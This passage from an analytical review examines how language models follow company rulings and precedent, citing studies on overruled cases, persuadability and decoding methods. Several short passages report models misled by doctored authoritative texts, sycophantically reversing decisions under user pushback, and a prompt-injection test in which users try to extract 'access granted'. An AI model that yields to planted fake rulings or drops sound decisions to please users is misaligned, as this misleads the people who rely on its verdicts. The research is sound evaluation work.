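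Many current models write out their reasoning before they decide, which could in principle make the reasons more informative. The evidence so far is indirect. Katz and Zamir found that requiring reasons had little effect on models' decisions. The models may in effect have decided before giving reasons, but they also followed the written rule so closely that reasons had little room to change anything. Che and Wu could partly predict the result before a model wrote anything, which also suggests that models lean towards a result early, though their models were smaller.

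A tester can examine the written reasoning more directly by editing it. Suppose the model has written that the bronchitis customer reported her illness too late under the flu ruling. The tester stops the model there, changes the sentence to say that the ruling doesn't cover her, and lets the model finish. If it now waives the fee, its decision depended on that step. If it still refuses, the step probably didn't decide the case. A changed verdict doesn't prove that the original reasoning was complete, since something the model never wrote down may have led it to that sentence.

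A simpler check needs no access to the model's reasoning. If the model refuses one waiver because the customer reported her illness late, it should also refuse a customer it would prefer to help who reports late. If it grants that customer a waiver, the company can conclude that lateness didn't govern the first decision either, however well the opinion cited the record.

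## Whether models can tell which rulings bind

A court has to work out which earlier rulings bind it before it follows any of them, so a model that followed every retrieved ruling, whether or not it applied, wouldn't be following precedent.

A model has to make four checks to tell whether a retrieved ruling binds, and a ruling can fail any of them. In each example below, the electricity company's search has returned something for the bronchitis request that the model shouldn't simply follow.

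- Relevance. The ruling refused a waiver to a customer who forgot to pay while on holiday. It shares many words with the new request but has nothing to do with illness.
- Validity. The ruling is the one about the flu customer, but the company overruled it last month.
- Authority. The ruling refused a waiver for an illness reported late, but a trainee wrote it as a practice exercise.
- Consistency. The search returns the flu ruling along with another that waived the fee for a customer who reported pneumonia late.

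### Rulings that only look relevant

A ruling that only resembles the right one can make a model's answer worse. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, points out that documents which seem relevant but aren't have this effect. Models do discount such documents to some extent. In the refund experiments, recorded outcomes had much less influence when the past cases concerned a different situation.

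When no retrieved ruling is on point, the model should rely on none of them. Models are worse at rejecting every option than at picking a correct one, at least in exams. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, gave models multiple-choice law questions, then replaced each correct answer with "None of the provided options is correct". Average accuracy on three law tests fell from 87.3% to 51.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.6% to 46.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. It also fell on medical tests, by 29 and 19 percentage points respectively, so the problem isn't specific to law. Some of the drop may come from training on real exams, where one of the options is nearly always right.

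*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) uses a task closer to precedent. A model reads an excerpt from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, then picks that case's holding (the court's answer to the legal question) from five candidates. The wrong candidates are the most similarly worded holdings from other citations. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, the researchers replaced the right holding, making "none of these" the correct answer. This design can distinguish a model that recognises the right authority from one that picks the closest wording.

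### Comparing cases by their factors

To decide more exactly whether an old case covers a new one, researchers in AI and law describe each case by its factors. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) defines a factor as a stereotypical fact pattern that favours one side. CATO, an early program for teaching law students to argue from cases, has 13 factors for each side of a trade secret dispute. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee, and weaker if the plaintiff disclosed the secret during negotiations.

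On a strict version of this approach, an old case binds a new one if

W₁ ⊆ W₂ and L₂ ⊆ L₁

Here W₁ and L₁ are the factors in the old case that favoured the winner and the loser, and W₂ and L₂ are the factors in the new case that favour those same sides. In words, the new case has every factor that helped the old winner and no additional factor that helps the old loser.

In the flu ruling, late reporting favoured the company and illness favoured the customer. The bronchitis request has the same two factors, so the ruling binds. If the customer had been unconscious until after the due date, that extra factor in her favour would let the company distinguish the ruling. Politeness matters only if it is on the company's list of factors. The list therefore settles in advance which differences count, which the purely formal limits on distinguishing failed to do.

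Lawyers can dispute a distinction between cases as well as draw one. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) gives two main ways to challenge a cited precedent: citing another precedent that shares factors with the new case and went the other way, or pointing to a factor, present in only one of the two cases, that weakens the argument. In the paper's example, the plaintiff in the precedent had taken security measures and won on the issue of whether it had kept its secret. The new plaintiff had also taken security measures, but had disclosed the secret to outsiders. It can try to play down that distinction by replying that it restricted the disclosures. According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021), CATO allows one factor to cancel another in this way only if both fall under the same heading in its hierarchy of factors.

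A prompt can take a language model through a similar procedure. In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025), the model starts from a default outcome and plays both sides of a debate. The opponent may cite a past case with the opposite outcome only if the new case has all of that past case's factors, and the proponent may answer with past cases under a similar restriction. The prompt also includes an instruction not to consider whether factors are positive or negative, presumably so that the past cases determine the outcome rather than the model's own view of the factors.

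The procedure depends on the model identifying the right factors, and some are easy to confuse. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* contrasts information that someone could obtain by reverse engineering a product with information that the defendant actually obtained that way. Similarly, a company's model would have to distinguish a customer who couldn't report her illness in time from one who could have but didn't. Extra reasoning may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) tested models on legal reasoning with CATO's hierarchy and concluded that longer reasoning does not always produce better results.

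### Noticing that a court has overruled a case

Factors show whether an old ruling covers the new case, but not whether it is still in force. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models could recognise an overruling in the opinion that announced it. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases, each made up of a later decision and the decision or decisions that it expressly overruled. The model always had the full text of the later decision, with a median length of 17,607 words, and did three tasks:

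1. Name every case that the decision overruled.
2. Say whether the later case overruled the earlier one. The right answer was always "true".
3. Say whether the earlier case overruled the later one. The right answer was always "false".

For the last two tasks, the model could also answer "unknown".

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
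| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

When models erred in the naming task, they typically named only one of two cases the Court had overruled, named a case that the opinion merely mentioned, or invented an answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered that a 1914 decision had overruled a 1925 case that the opinion never mentioned.

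The low scores for confirming an overruling partly reflect caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the overruled case for 173 pairs but confirmed the overruling for only 100, so for at least 73 pairs it named the case without confirming the overruling. It answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only 3 times but wrongly answered "false" for 55 pairs, which is the more dangerous mistake because someone might rely on an overruled precedent. The high scores in the last column mean little, since a model could get them by comparing dates.

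GPT-5, the newest of the five, was best at confirming an overruling but no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at naming the overruled case. It did much better on recent law, naming the overruled cases for 82.5% of decisions since 1954, 53.9% of those from 1882 to 1953 and 35.3% of earlier ones, though the earliest group has only 17 pairs. All five models date from 2025, and the strongest models now would probably do better. Company rulings are also shorter and more recent than most of these opinions.

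In other respects the test was easier than a real search, because the overruling was explicit and the opinion containing it was in the context. An opinion doesn't show that it was later overruled, so a model that retrieves only the old case can't tell from its text. Lawyers check for this with citators, commercial services that flag cases later courts have treated negatively. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) tests whether models can do the same work, including recognising when a later court criticised or distinguished a case without overruling it.

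The risk of retrieving an overturned ruling is large enough to affect how people build search tools. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions on appeal. The researchers judged searching case law alone too unreliable for practical use, and searched briefs and internal documents that included alerts about overturned cases.

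### When the newest rule is the wrong one

A model that always prefers the latest text can apply the wrong rule, because rules usually take effect on a certain date and a dispute may concern earlier events. If the electricity company relaxed its reporting rule in April, a late payment in March might still come under the old one.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) contains 312 questions about German statutes that had changed. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because a signed letter was no longer required as of that January. In another, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, though one was available. This was unlawful at the time, but the law changed that August to allow it.

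Without documents, models did very badly on changes to the law made after their training. On the older disputes, even GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus often applied the current law. Web search gave unstable gains and favoured newer law when an older version governed. Extracting the date of the facts, then removing all versions of the law not in force on that date before the model answered, worked much better on every kind of question.

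Dates can also distort the search itself. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment in which Fang and colleagues added invented publication dates to passages without changing their content. The language models ranking the passages moved up those with recent dates.

### Genuine laws and doctored ones

A search might also return a text with no authority. Molfetta and colleagues tested this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union laws in which one affects the other, for instance by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. Each model answered without documents, then with both laws, and then with versions of the laws that another model had rewritten to point to a wrong answer. The prompt warned that details in the texts might be incomplete or misleading. The researchers ran a similar test with medical questions and passages.

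| Model | EU law, no documents | EU law, genuine texts | EU law, doctored texts | Medicine, doctored texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 54.8% |
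| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 18.8% |

The better models handled these relations very well when given genuine texts. With doctored texts, all but one scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the texts were steering them toward wrong answers, not just confusing them. GPT-OSS-120B must have answered wrongly on at least 79% of the questions it had got right without documents. Doctoring only a fifth of the text lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score to 35.7%.

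Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models over-trust text that looks authoritative, and that this problem is worse in law than in medicine and worse in larger models. Their numbers support the first conclusion much better than the other two.

Only the two GPT-OSS models resisted doctored medical texts much better than doctored laws. Gemini did slightly better in medicine, and the other four models did worse. The materials also differed, since a model wrote the medical passages while the legal ones came from real legislation.

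The effect of size comes mainly from comparing different families of models. Within the same family, accuracy on doctored laws rose slightly from Qwen-3 4B to 8B and hardly changed from GPT-OSS-20B to GPT-OSS-120B. The paper also relies on a "citation sycophancy index", in which a higher score means more resistance to false authority:

CSI = 1 − (KG − KC) / (1 − KC)

The resistance score simplifies to (1 − KG) / (1 − KC), where KG is a model's accuracy with genuine texts and KC is its accuracy with doctored ones. This is the error rate with genuine texts divided by the error rate with doctored texts, so a model can score as more resistant just by misreading more genuine laws. Llama-3.1 8B scores 46.9% and GPT-OSS-120B scores 8.7%. If GPT-OSS-120B had resisted doctored texts as well as Llama did, it would still have scored only 11%, because it made so few mistakes with genuine ones.

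It's also unclear how a model should have caught the forgeries. One question was which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had replaced the rules for saithe but not for herring. The doctored version put "UNIFORM" in the title, added a sentence applying the regulation to all fishing voyages, and moved the herring provisions elsewhere. A careful lawyer with only that text might well have concluded that it covered both fish. To avoid that mistake, the model had to recall the real regulation and rely on that knowledge over an official-looking document.

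That is the opposite of what a company wants when it supplies a genuine ruling, and the text doesn't always show whether a ruling is genuine. The model needs some sign of authority that, unlike polished legal wording, a forger can't copy.

### Two rulings that disagree

*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) formalises a common rule that courts use when precedents conflict, which is to follow the most recent decision of the highest court. The rule puts rank before date, so a supreme court's 2019 decision prevails over a lower court's 2024 decision. The paper also shows that the rule can leave a tie between two binding precedents with opposite outcomes.

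To apply any such rule, a model first has to notice the conflict. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) hid two contradictory answers to a question in a long text. With texts of about 1,000 words, models nearly always gave one answer without mentioning the other. The prompt asked for only a name, which discouraged them from mentioning both, but even without that instruction they failed to report a large majority of the contradictions.

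These conflicts were over facts, and models may notice conflicts more often when the texts are rulings. If they don't, the electricity company's model will apply either the flu ruling or the pneumonia ruling, probably whichever matches its disposition, and leave out the other, so readers of its opinion won't know the other ruling existed. A company can check for this by asking the model to list every retrieved ruling and its outcome before it decides.

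### The better advocate

Even when a model has the right rulings in its context, users may dispute what they mean. A customer can argue that the flu ruling doesn't apply to her, and a good decision-maker should be open to that argument without giving in just because someone argues well.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models of varying skill acted as advocates and wrote arguments for each side. Twenty combinations of model and reasoning setting then judged each case after reading one argument per side. Because the advocates switched sides at random, each should have won half the time if argument quality made no difference.

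The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and 91% of the time. Some of this advantage is appropriate, since better arguments should win more close cases. But the model judges in effect ranked GPT-4o's arguments lowest, and two law graduates who compared the arguments did not, so the models were probably responding to some features that lawyers don't find important. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons.

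Low persuadability wasn't always a good sign. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least swayed by the quality of the advocates, but it changed its decision in 58% of trials when the researchers reversed the order of the parties, compared with 11 to 38% for the other judges. It seems to have been unable to tell the arguments apart.

Part of that is ordinary inconsistency. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 similarly hard questions to three older models 20 times each, with identical wording and settings meant to remove randomness. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. In Suttle and Lillis's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time when it saw no arguments. Two runs would disagree in roughly 8 to 15% of cases anyway, so the 11% of decisions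 that changed when the parties swapped places may not be an effect of order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 97% consistent without arguments but changed 18% of its decisions after the swap, so order clearly mattered for that model.

Suttle and Lillis also tried one-sided persuasion. Each judge decided a case without hearing arguments, then read an argument for the other side. In one version, the conversation included the judge's first decision.

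| Judge | Changed its decision after the argument | Same, with its first decision in view |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 74% | 46% |
| Magistral Small | 86% | 92% |

The large commercial models mostly held to their own view of a case, while the small and open models usually gave it up. Claude was an exception, becoming far more willing to back down when its earlier decision was in its context. In the experiments on facts, an earlier answer had made it less willing to accept a contradicting sentence. Suttle and Lillis attribute the backing down to training that rewards agreeing with the user. A customer who disputes a company's decision in the same conversation may therefore get a different one, even if the ruling behind the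 first was sound.

With all judges pooled, arguments that opened with a precedent had about 26% higher odds of winning than those that opened with a statute or other legal text. Suttle and Lillis caution that this is more likely because cases with a supporting precedent are stronger than because mentioning the precedent helps. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, opening with a precedent was associated with lower odds of winning. None of these trials tested whether advocacy could defeat a binding ruling supplied to the judge, which is what a company would most want to know.

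### When the search finds half the law

All of this assumes that the governing ruling is in the context. If the search finds a general rule but misses the ruling that limits it, the model might do worse than with no documents.

A preprint that kannan summarises in *Reasoning Over Recall* tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 239 legal questions from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. The models answered each question once from memory and once with retrieved legal texts, with the controlling precedent always withheld. For questions on hearsay, roughly evidence about what someone said outside court, the system could retrieve the Federal Rules of Evidence but not *Crawford v. Washington*. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution bars some statements that the rules would admit.

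Accuracy fell from 87% to 78% overall, and by 21 percentage points on hearsay. The drop ranged from 3.8 points when the prompt told models to consider real-world consequences to 12.1 points when it told them to read the law strictly by its wording. On kannan's interpretation, models that had learned *Crawford* in training stopped using it once the rule was in their context.

The drop is probably real, but the evidence for that explanation is weak. The design kannan describes in *Technical Setup of "Reasoning Over Recall"* has no condition in which the models also received the missing precedent. Without one, we can't tell whether the gap in the retrieved law caused the errors or any added legal text would have. The hearsay questions, from LegalBench, are also a poor fit because they test whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay. That depends on the definition in the rules, which *Crawford*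 doesn't change. Models that read the exceptions to the hearsay rule may have confused admissible hearsay with evidence that isn't hearsay.

Other studies give some support to the general worry. In *NyayaRAG* (2025), which predicted judgments in Indian cases, the score for models' explanations fell from 4.21 to 3.45 when the models were given precedents without statutes. In *Evaluating Structure-Aware Retrieval and Safety in Statute-Centric Legal QA*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues found that models often invent answers about fire-safety regulations when the relevant provisions are spread across several linked documents and the search misses some of them.

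A company's private record raises a slightly different problem. Models may know *Crawford* from training, but none learned the flu ruling that way. If the search returns the policy "we waive late fees for illness" but misses the ruling that requires prompt notice, the model can't recall the ruling from training. It will correctly apply the text it was given and grant the waiver, even without prompt notice.

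### Whether better models will outgrow these failures

Most of these are arguably failures of competence, and models are improving quickly. GPT-5 confirmed overrulings that weaker models missed, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 97.5% of questions about how one law affects another, and the large commercial models were much harder to talk out of a decision than the small ones. Models should keep getting better at finding factors, noticing conflicts and reading long opinions.

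Progress on following rules has been uneven, though. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, on legal citation tasks governed by a long, detailed manual. Its accuracy rose from 42.2% to 63.1% when the prompt included the exact rules each task needed. It still failed more than a third of the tasks, even though it didn't have to search for the rules.

Some failures to tell which rulings bind would persist even in a more capable model, because the model lacks information about a ruling's status. If the company overruled a ruling last month, but the ruling carries no mark and the later decision isn't in the context, the model can't tell that it was overruled. The same goes for a well-made forgery, or a practice exercise that someone filed with the real rulings. An excellent judge with the same papers would make the same mistakes. Whoever keeps the record has to supply the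 missing information.

Errors in the record may even do more harm when the model is better. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of Thai legal questions, found that the strongest models gained the most from seeing the law in force. They gained up to 1.35 points where the old law had been repealed, on a scale where open models reached at most 5.75. The paper attributes this to these models building their answers on the text they receive, so they would also build an answer on a repealed law if the search returned one. A model that can find the one relevant difference between two cases can also find a plausible excuse for avoiding a ruling that goes against its training.

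## Ways to make a case record decide

An organisation that wants its case record to decide cases can instruct the model to follow the record, change how the model computes its answer, retrain the model, or stop asking it for the verdict. Each option leaves the model less discretion than the one before and generally takes more work.

### Instructions that say which source wins

The easiest design is to add a few sentences to the prompt. The electricity company could tell the model to follow a ruling on any request it covers, even if the model would have decided otherwise, to follow the written policy when no ruling covers the request, and to leave the decision to a person when rulings conflict. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose weights the company can't change.

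On factual questions, such instructions worked almost perfectly when Jeripity Venkata tested them with single sentences, but less well on Sun and colleagues' harder tasks.

The way the company labels its rulings may also help. Shih and colleagues compared several ways of making a false claim sound authoritative, such as citing evidence or naming a credible source. Having the speaker express confidence barely worked. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" changed how often the model followed the claim by only about one percentage point. A heading that gives a ruling's source and status should therefore influence the model more than the author's claim to be sure.

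The main weakness of an instruction is that the model still judges whether a ruling covers the request. A model inclined to waive the bronchitis customer's fee can obey the instruction and still decide that a ruling about flu doesn't cover bronchitis. The company can reduce this risk by having the model list the facts that decided the ruling and check each one against the new request before deciding.

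### Context-aware decoding

In *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023), the researchers changed the arithmetic instead of the prompt. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice at each step, once with the document in its context and once without. It then combines the two scores for each possible next token:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with context − α × score without context

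The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose a ruling requires approval, but the model is inclined to deny. With α = 1 and invented scores, the calculation is:

| | Approve | Deny | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the ruling | 0.2 | 1.8 | 17% |
| With the ruling | 1.0 | 1.4 | 40% |
| Adjusted | 2 × 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 2 × 1.4 − 1.8 = 1.0 | 69% |

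The ruling alone raised the model's score for approval, relative to denial, by 1.2, which was not enough to change the decision. The adjustment added another 1.2, and together they were enough to reverse it.

The method multiplies whatever effect a ruling already has, so a small effect on a firm inclination stays small. If the score for denial had started 6 points ahead and the ruling had closed the same 1.2, the adjusted probability of approval would be only about 3%. An even split would require α = 4. At that strength, irrelevant rulings become dangerous. If a ruling about a faulty meter had raised the probability of approving a borderline request from 45% to 52%, the adjusted probability would be 77%.

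#### What tests of the method found

Shi and colleagues tested the method on passages with swapped names, like those Longpre and colleagues used. An early Llama model with 30 billion parameters gave the altered answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the method. The largest instruction-tuned model they tested gained much less, rising from 73.0% to 77.1%. Nearly all current models are instruction-tuned, so most of them probably have less to gain.

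A retest by Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, produced less favorable results. They first established which facts each of four open models knew, then gave the models correct or false passages about those facts. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over the four models. Its last column shows results for the researchers' own method, adaptive regime routing.

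| Model's memory | Passage | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | Adaptive routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 82% | 46% | 83% |
| Correct | False | 3% | 0.4% | 22% |
| Correct | Correct | 82% | 39% | 85% |

Context-aware decoding did worse even when the passage was correct, partly because it garbled the answers. One model kept writing after giving the answer, and another stopped at "Alexander" when the answer was "Alexander Fleming". A system that only chooses between "approve" and "deny" would avoid most of these errors, so the retest is weaker evidence against using the method for verdicts than for written answers. The middle row is still a concern, because these models already followed false passages nearly every time, and the adjustment removed the few exceptions.

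Adaptive routing compares the model's confidence with and without the passage. It strengthens the passage's influence if the passage raises that confidence and weakens it otherwise. This is sensible for facts, but it would work against a binding ruling. In the worked example, the model gave denial a probability of 83% without the ruling and 60% with it. Adaptive routing would therefore slightly lower the chance of approval, from 40% to about 39%. In general, it preserves the answers the model was most confident in beforehand, which are the ones that most need to change when a ruling is binding.

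Subtracting the model's unaided scores can also cause errors when there is no conflict. In an example from *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026), the question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model could answer "Michael Gambon" without the passage, and the passage supported that answer. Ordinary decoding gave the right answer, but context-aware decoding gave "Richard Harris", the first actor.

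A case record could trigger a similar error. In the refund experiments, three correctly approved past cases lowered approval of new requests from 55% to 44%. Context-aware decoding would amplify that side effect too. If these average rates behaved like the approval probabilities for a single request, setting α = 1 would lower approval to about 34%.

Tao and Agrawal's alternative mostly chooses between the model's ordinary answers with and without the passage. They found that it rarely needed the subtraction.

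Running the model twice also doubles the computation, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) points out. The method needs the model's scores for each token, which many commercial services don't provide, so Tao and Agrawal couldn't run it on GPT-5.2.

The adjustment should shrink once a written opinion quotes the ruling. Both runs include everything the model has written so far, so the run "without" the ruling then contains it too, and the two runs should differ less. A company using this method would probably do better to have the model give its verdict before its reasons.

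### Training a model in how to use its context

Fine-tuning a model on a new policy turns that policy into a disposition, so the company has to retrain the model whenever the policy changes. Another kind of training teaches a model how to treat the documents it receives, while the record supplies their content.

*DisentQA* (2022) used altered passages to train models to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. With a case record, this method would show the ruling's outcome beside the model's unaided decision, so any conflict would be visible. But the answers that were supposed to come from memory still changed with the passage, so a company that wants to know the unaided decision should get it in a separate run, without the ruling.

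Later work has used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduced a method called Knowledgeable-R1. The model writes some answers to each question with a retrieved passage and others without it. Training compares both groups as possible responses to the question with the passage present and rewards the correct ones, so the model learns to give its remembered answer when the passage is false. The method also reduces the penalty for remembered answers that are worse, so that training doesn't eliminate them too early.

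The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning using retrieved passages.

| Model's memory | Passage | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Correct | False | 46.5% | 79.6% |
| Wrong | Correct | 72.2% | 69.1% |
| Wrong | False | 10.4% | 22.6% |

The third row is closest to a binding ruling, because there the model should follow the text in its context. Accuracy in that row fell by only about 3 percentage points, while resistance to false passages rose by 33 points. The researchers could also shift the balance back towards the passage by giving that part of the training more weight. So training a model to follow good documents better doesn't have to make it follow bad ones just as much, at least for facts.

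Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, pursued the same goal by adding a small component to the model instead of retraining all of it. Their system separately measures whether a passage is about the question, whether the passage is factually consistent with the question, and whether the model could have answered unaided, then gives the model these measurements as extra input. The rate at which misleading passages overrode the model was 29.3 percentage points lower than with prompting alone.

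Both methods depend on claims being true or false regardless of what the passage says. A rule such as "Illness excuses late payment only if the customer reports it in time" holds only because the company decided it. Training a model to follow precedent would therefore need a different reward, one that the model earns by reaching the outcome a relevant, valid ruling requires and by ignoring irrelevant and overruled ones. The rulings would also have to come from many invented companies and conflict from one company to another. Otherwise, the model could learn to be strict about late fees without learning to follow rulings.

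### Models trained to apply a supplied policy

OpenAI has done something close to this with written policies. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that take a policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and classify the content. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts.

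The training made a clear difference. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model has to classify each text under several policies at once. The larger safeguard model classified 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy, compared with 32.5% for the model OpenAI built it from, 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning, and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. None of the published tests gives separate results for cases where the policy contradicts what the model would have decided without it, so they don't show how often the policy overrides the model's own judgment.

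OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone. The classifier never sees the policy and infers the boundaries between categories from the labels. This supports using case records, since past decisions evidently contain information that the written rules leave out. But a trained classifier stores that information in its weights, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

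Reasoning about each item also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI has used as much as 16% of total compute for safety reasoning in some launches, and it uses smaller classifiers to choose which content the slower reasoning model examines.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* gives advice on writing policies that would also suit a case record. It recommends stating which policy takes precedence in a conflict, sending ambiguous cases to a person, and including four to six short borderline examples. A company could use its rulings as those examples, but only a few at a time, because the guide suggests that policies work best at about 400 to 600 tokens. It also warns that each added policy reduces accuracy somewhat.

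A model trained to apply policies may not be better at ignoring instructions hidden in the content it judges. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could trick models into saying "access granted" against their instructions. The smaller safeguard model resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it came from. The test used them as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, but a customer could also write an invented ruling into a waiver request.

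*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, shows that considerable difficulty remains. It gives a model a conversation and a policy, and the model must identify which of the policy's rules the conversation violated. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. Its score fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions to others, and to 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts that training could not have covered.

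These scores understate how reliably a model would apply a single ruling. The policies average about 21 rules, so a model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right in only about 53% of cases. The fall to 35.3% is more relevant to precedent, because a ruling often works as an exception to a general rule, as the flu ruling does to the policy of excusing illness.

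Training for this task is still improving. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a small guard model that judges a text separately against each policy in a numbered list. Most of its improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than the earlier training on examples.

### Taking the verdict away from the model

In all these designs, a language model still decides. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, let stored decisions settle the outcome by vote instead. They built the system for moderating posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. It handles each post in five steps:

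1. A model called NoteCap writes a structured description of the post. This contains six to eight suspicious passages copied from the original, a summary of the main claim, and the post's topic, subtopic and type of expression.
2. An embedding model turns the description into a vector.
3. A search finds the 16 stored cases with the closest vectors.
4. Each of those cases votes for its own stored label, but only if its similarity to the post reaches a threshold set for that case.
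5. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a person.

Suppose the electricity company used this system for the bronchitis request and retrieved five rulings. The numbers are invented.

| Stored ruling | Similarity | Its threshold | Stored outcome | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu, reported late | 0.91 | 0.85 | Refuse | Refuse |
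| Migraine, reported late | 0.88 | 0.84 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Pneumonia, reported late | 0.87 | 0.86 | Waive | Waive |
| Broken leg, reported in time | 0.86 | 0.90 | Waive | None |
| Forgot to pay while on holiday | 0.80 | 0.88 | Refuse | None |

The company refuses the bronchitis customer a waiver by two votes to one, without a model judging whether the customer deserves one. If the company overrules the flu and migraine rulings and changes their stored outcomes, the next such customer gets a waiver by three votes to none.

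The search also can't reject a ruling because of its outcome, since the vectors don't contain the stored outcomes. Case Law Grounding, the earlier method that also ended in a vote, showed a language model each case's outcome when it judged the case's relevance.

#### What happened when 10,000 labels changed

Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on 50,000 posts about relations between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then introduced four exemptions, such as one for posts that discuss one person factually without generalising about a whole sex, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts. CaseLaw adapted through changes to its stored cases, without retraining.

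The table gives recall, the share of posts at each risk level that a system labels correctly, averaged over the four levels.

| System | Before the change | After |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a fine-tuned model that reads retrieved cases | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Model that reads retrieved cases with their old labels | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Model that reads only the policy | 49.8% | 46.1% |

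CaseLaw clearly adapted to the change. It lost only about a point, whereas a system that ignored the change would have been wrong about most of the fifth of posts that were relabelled.

The comparison with Class-RAG is only indirect evidence that a vote follows changed rulings better than a model that reads them. If Class-RAG had kept giving exactly the same answers, it would have been right on about 79% of the four-fifths of posts whose labels hadn't changed, or 63% of all posts, plus any old mistakes that happened to match the new labels. Its actual score of 66.1% is about what we would expect if it had not adapted at all.

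This could mean that Class-RAG's trained disposition overrode the new labels in its context, or that nobody updated its library. Lu and colleagues describe the library as editable but don't report whether they edited it for this test. Results from the model that read cases with old labels don't settle the question either, because the researchers deliberately left its library unchanged. A fairer test would give a language model the same 16 updated cases that CaseLaw uses for its vote.

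Changing the record also took a lot of work. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 stored cases needed new labels. In ordinary use, moderators search with example posts and keywords for cases that a new rule may affect, then check them by hand.

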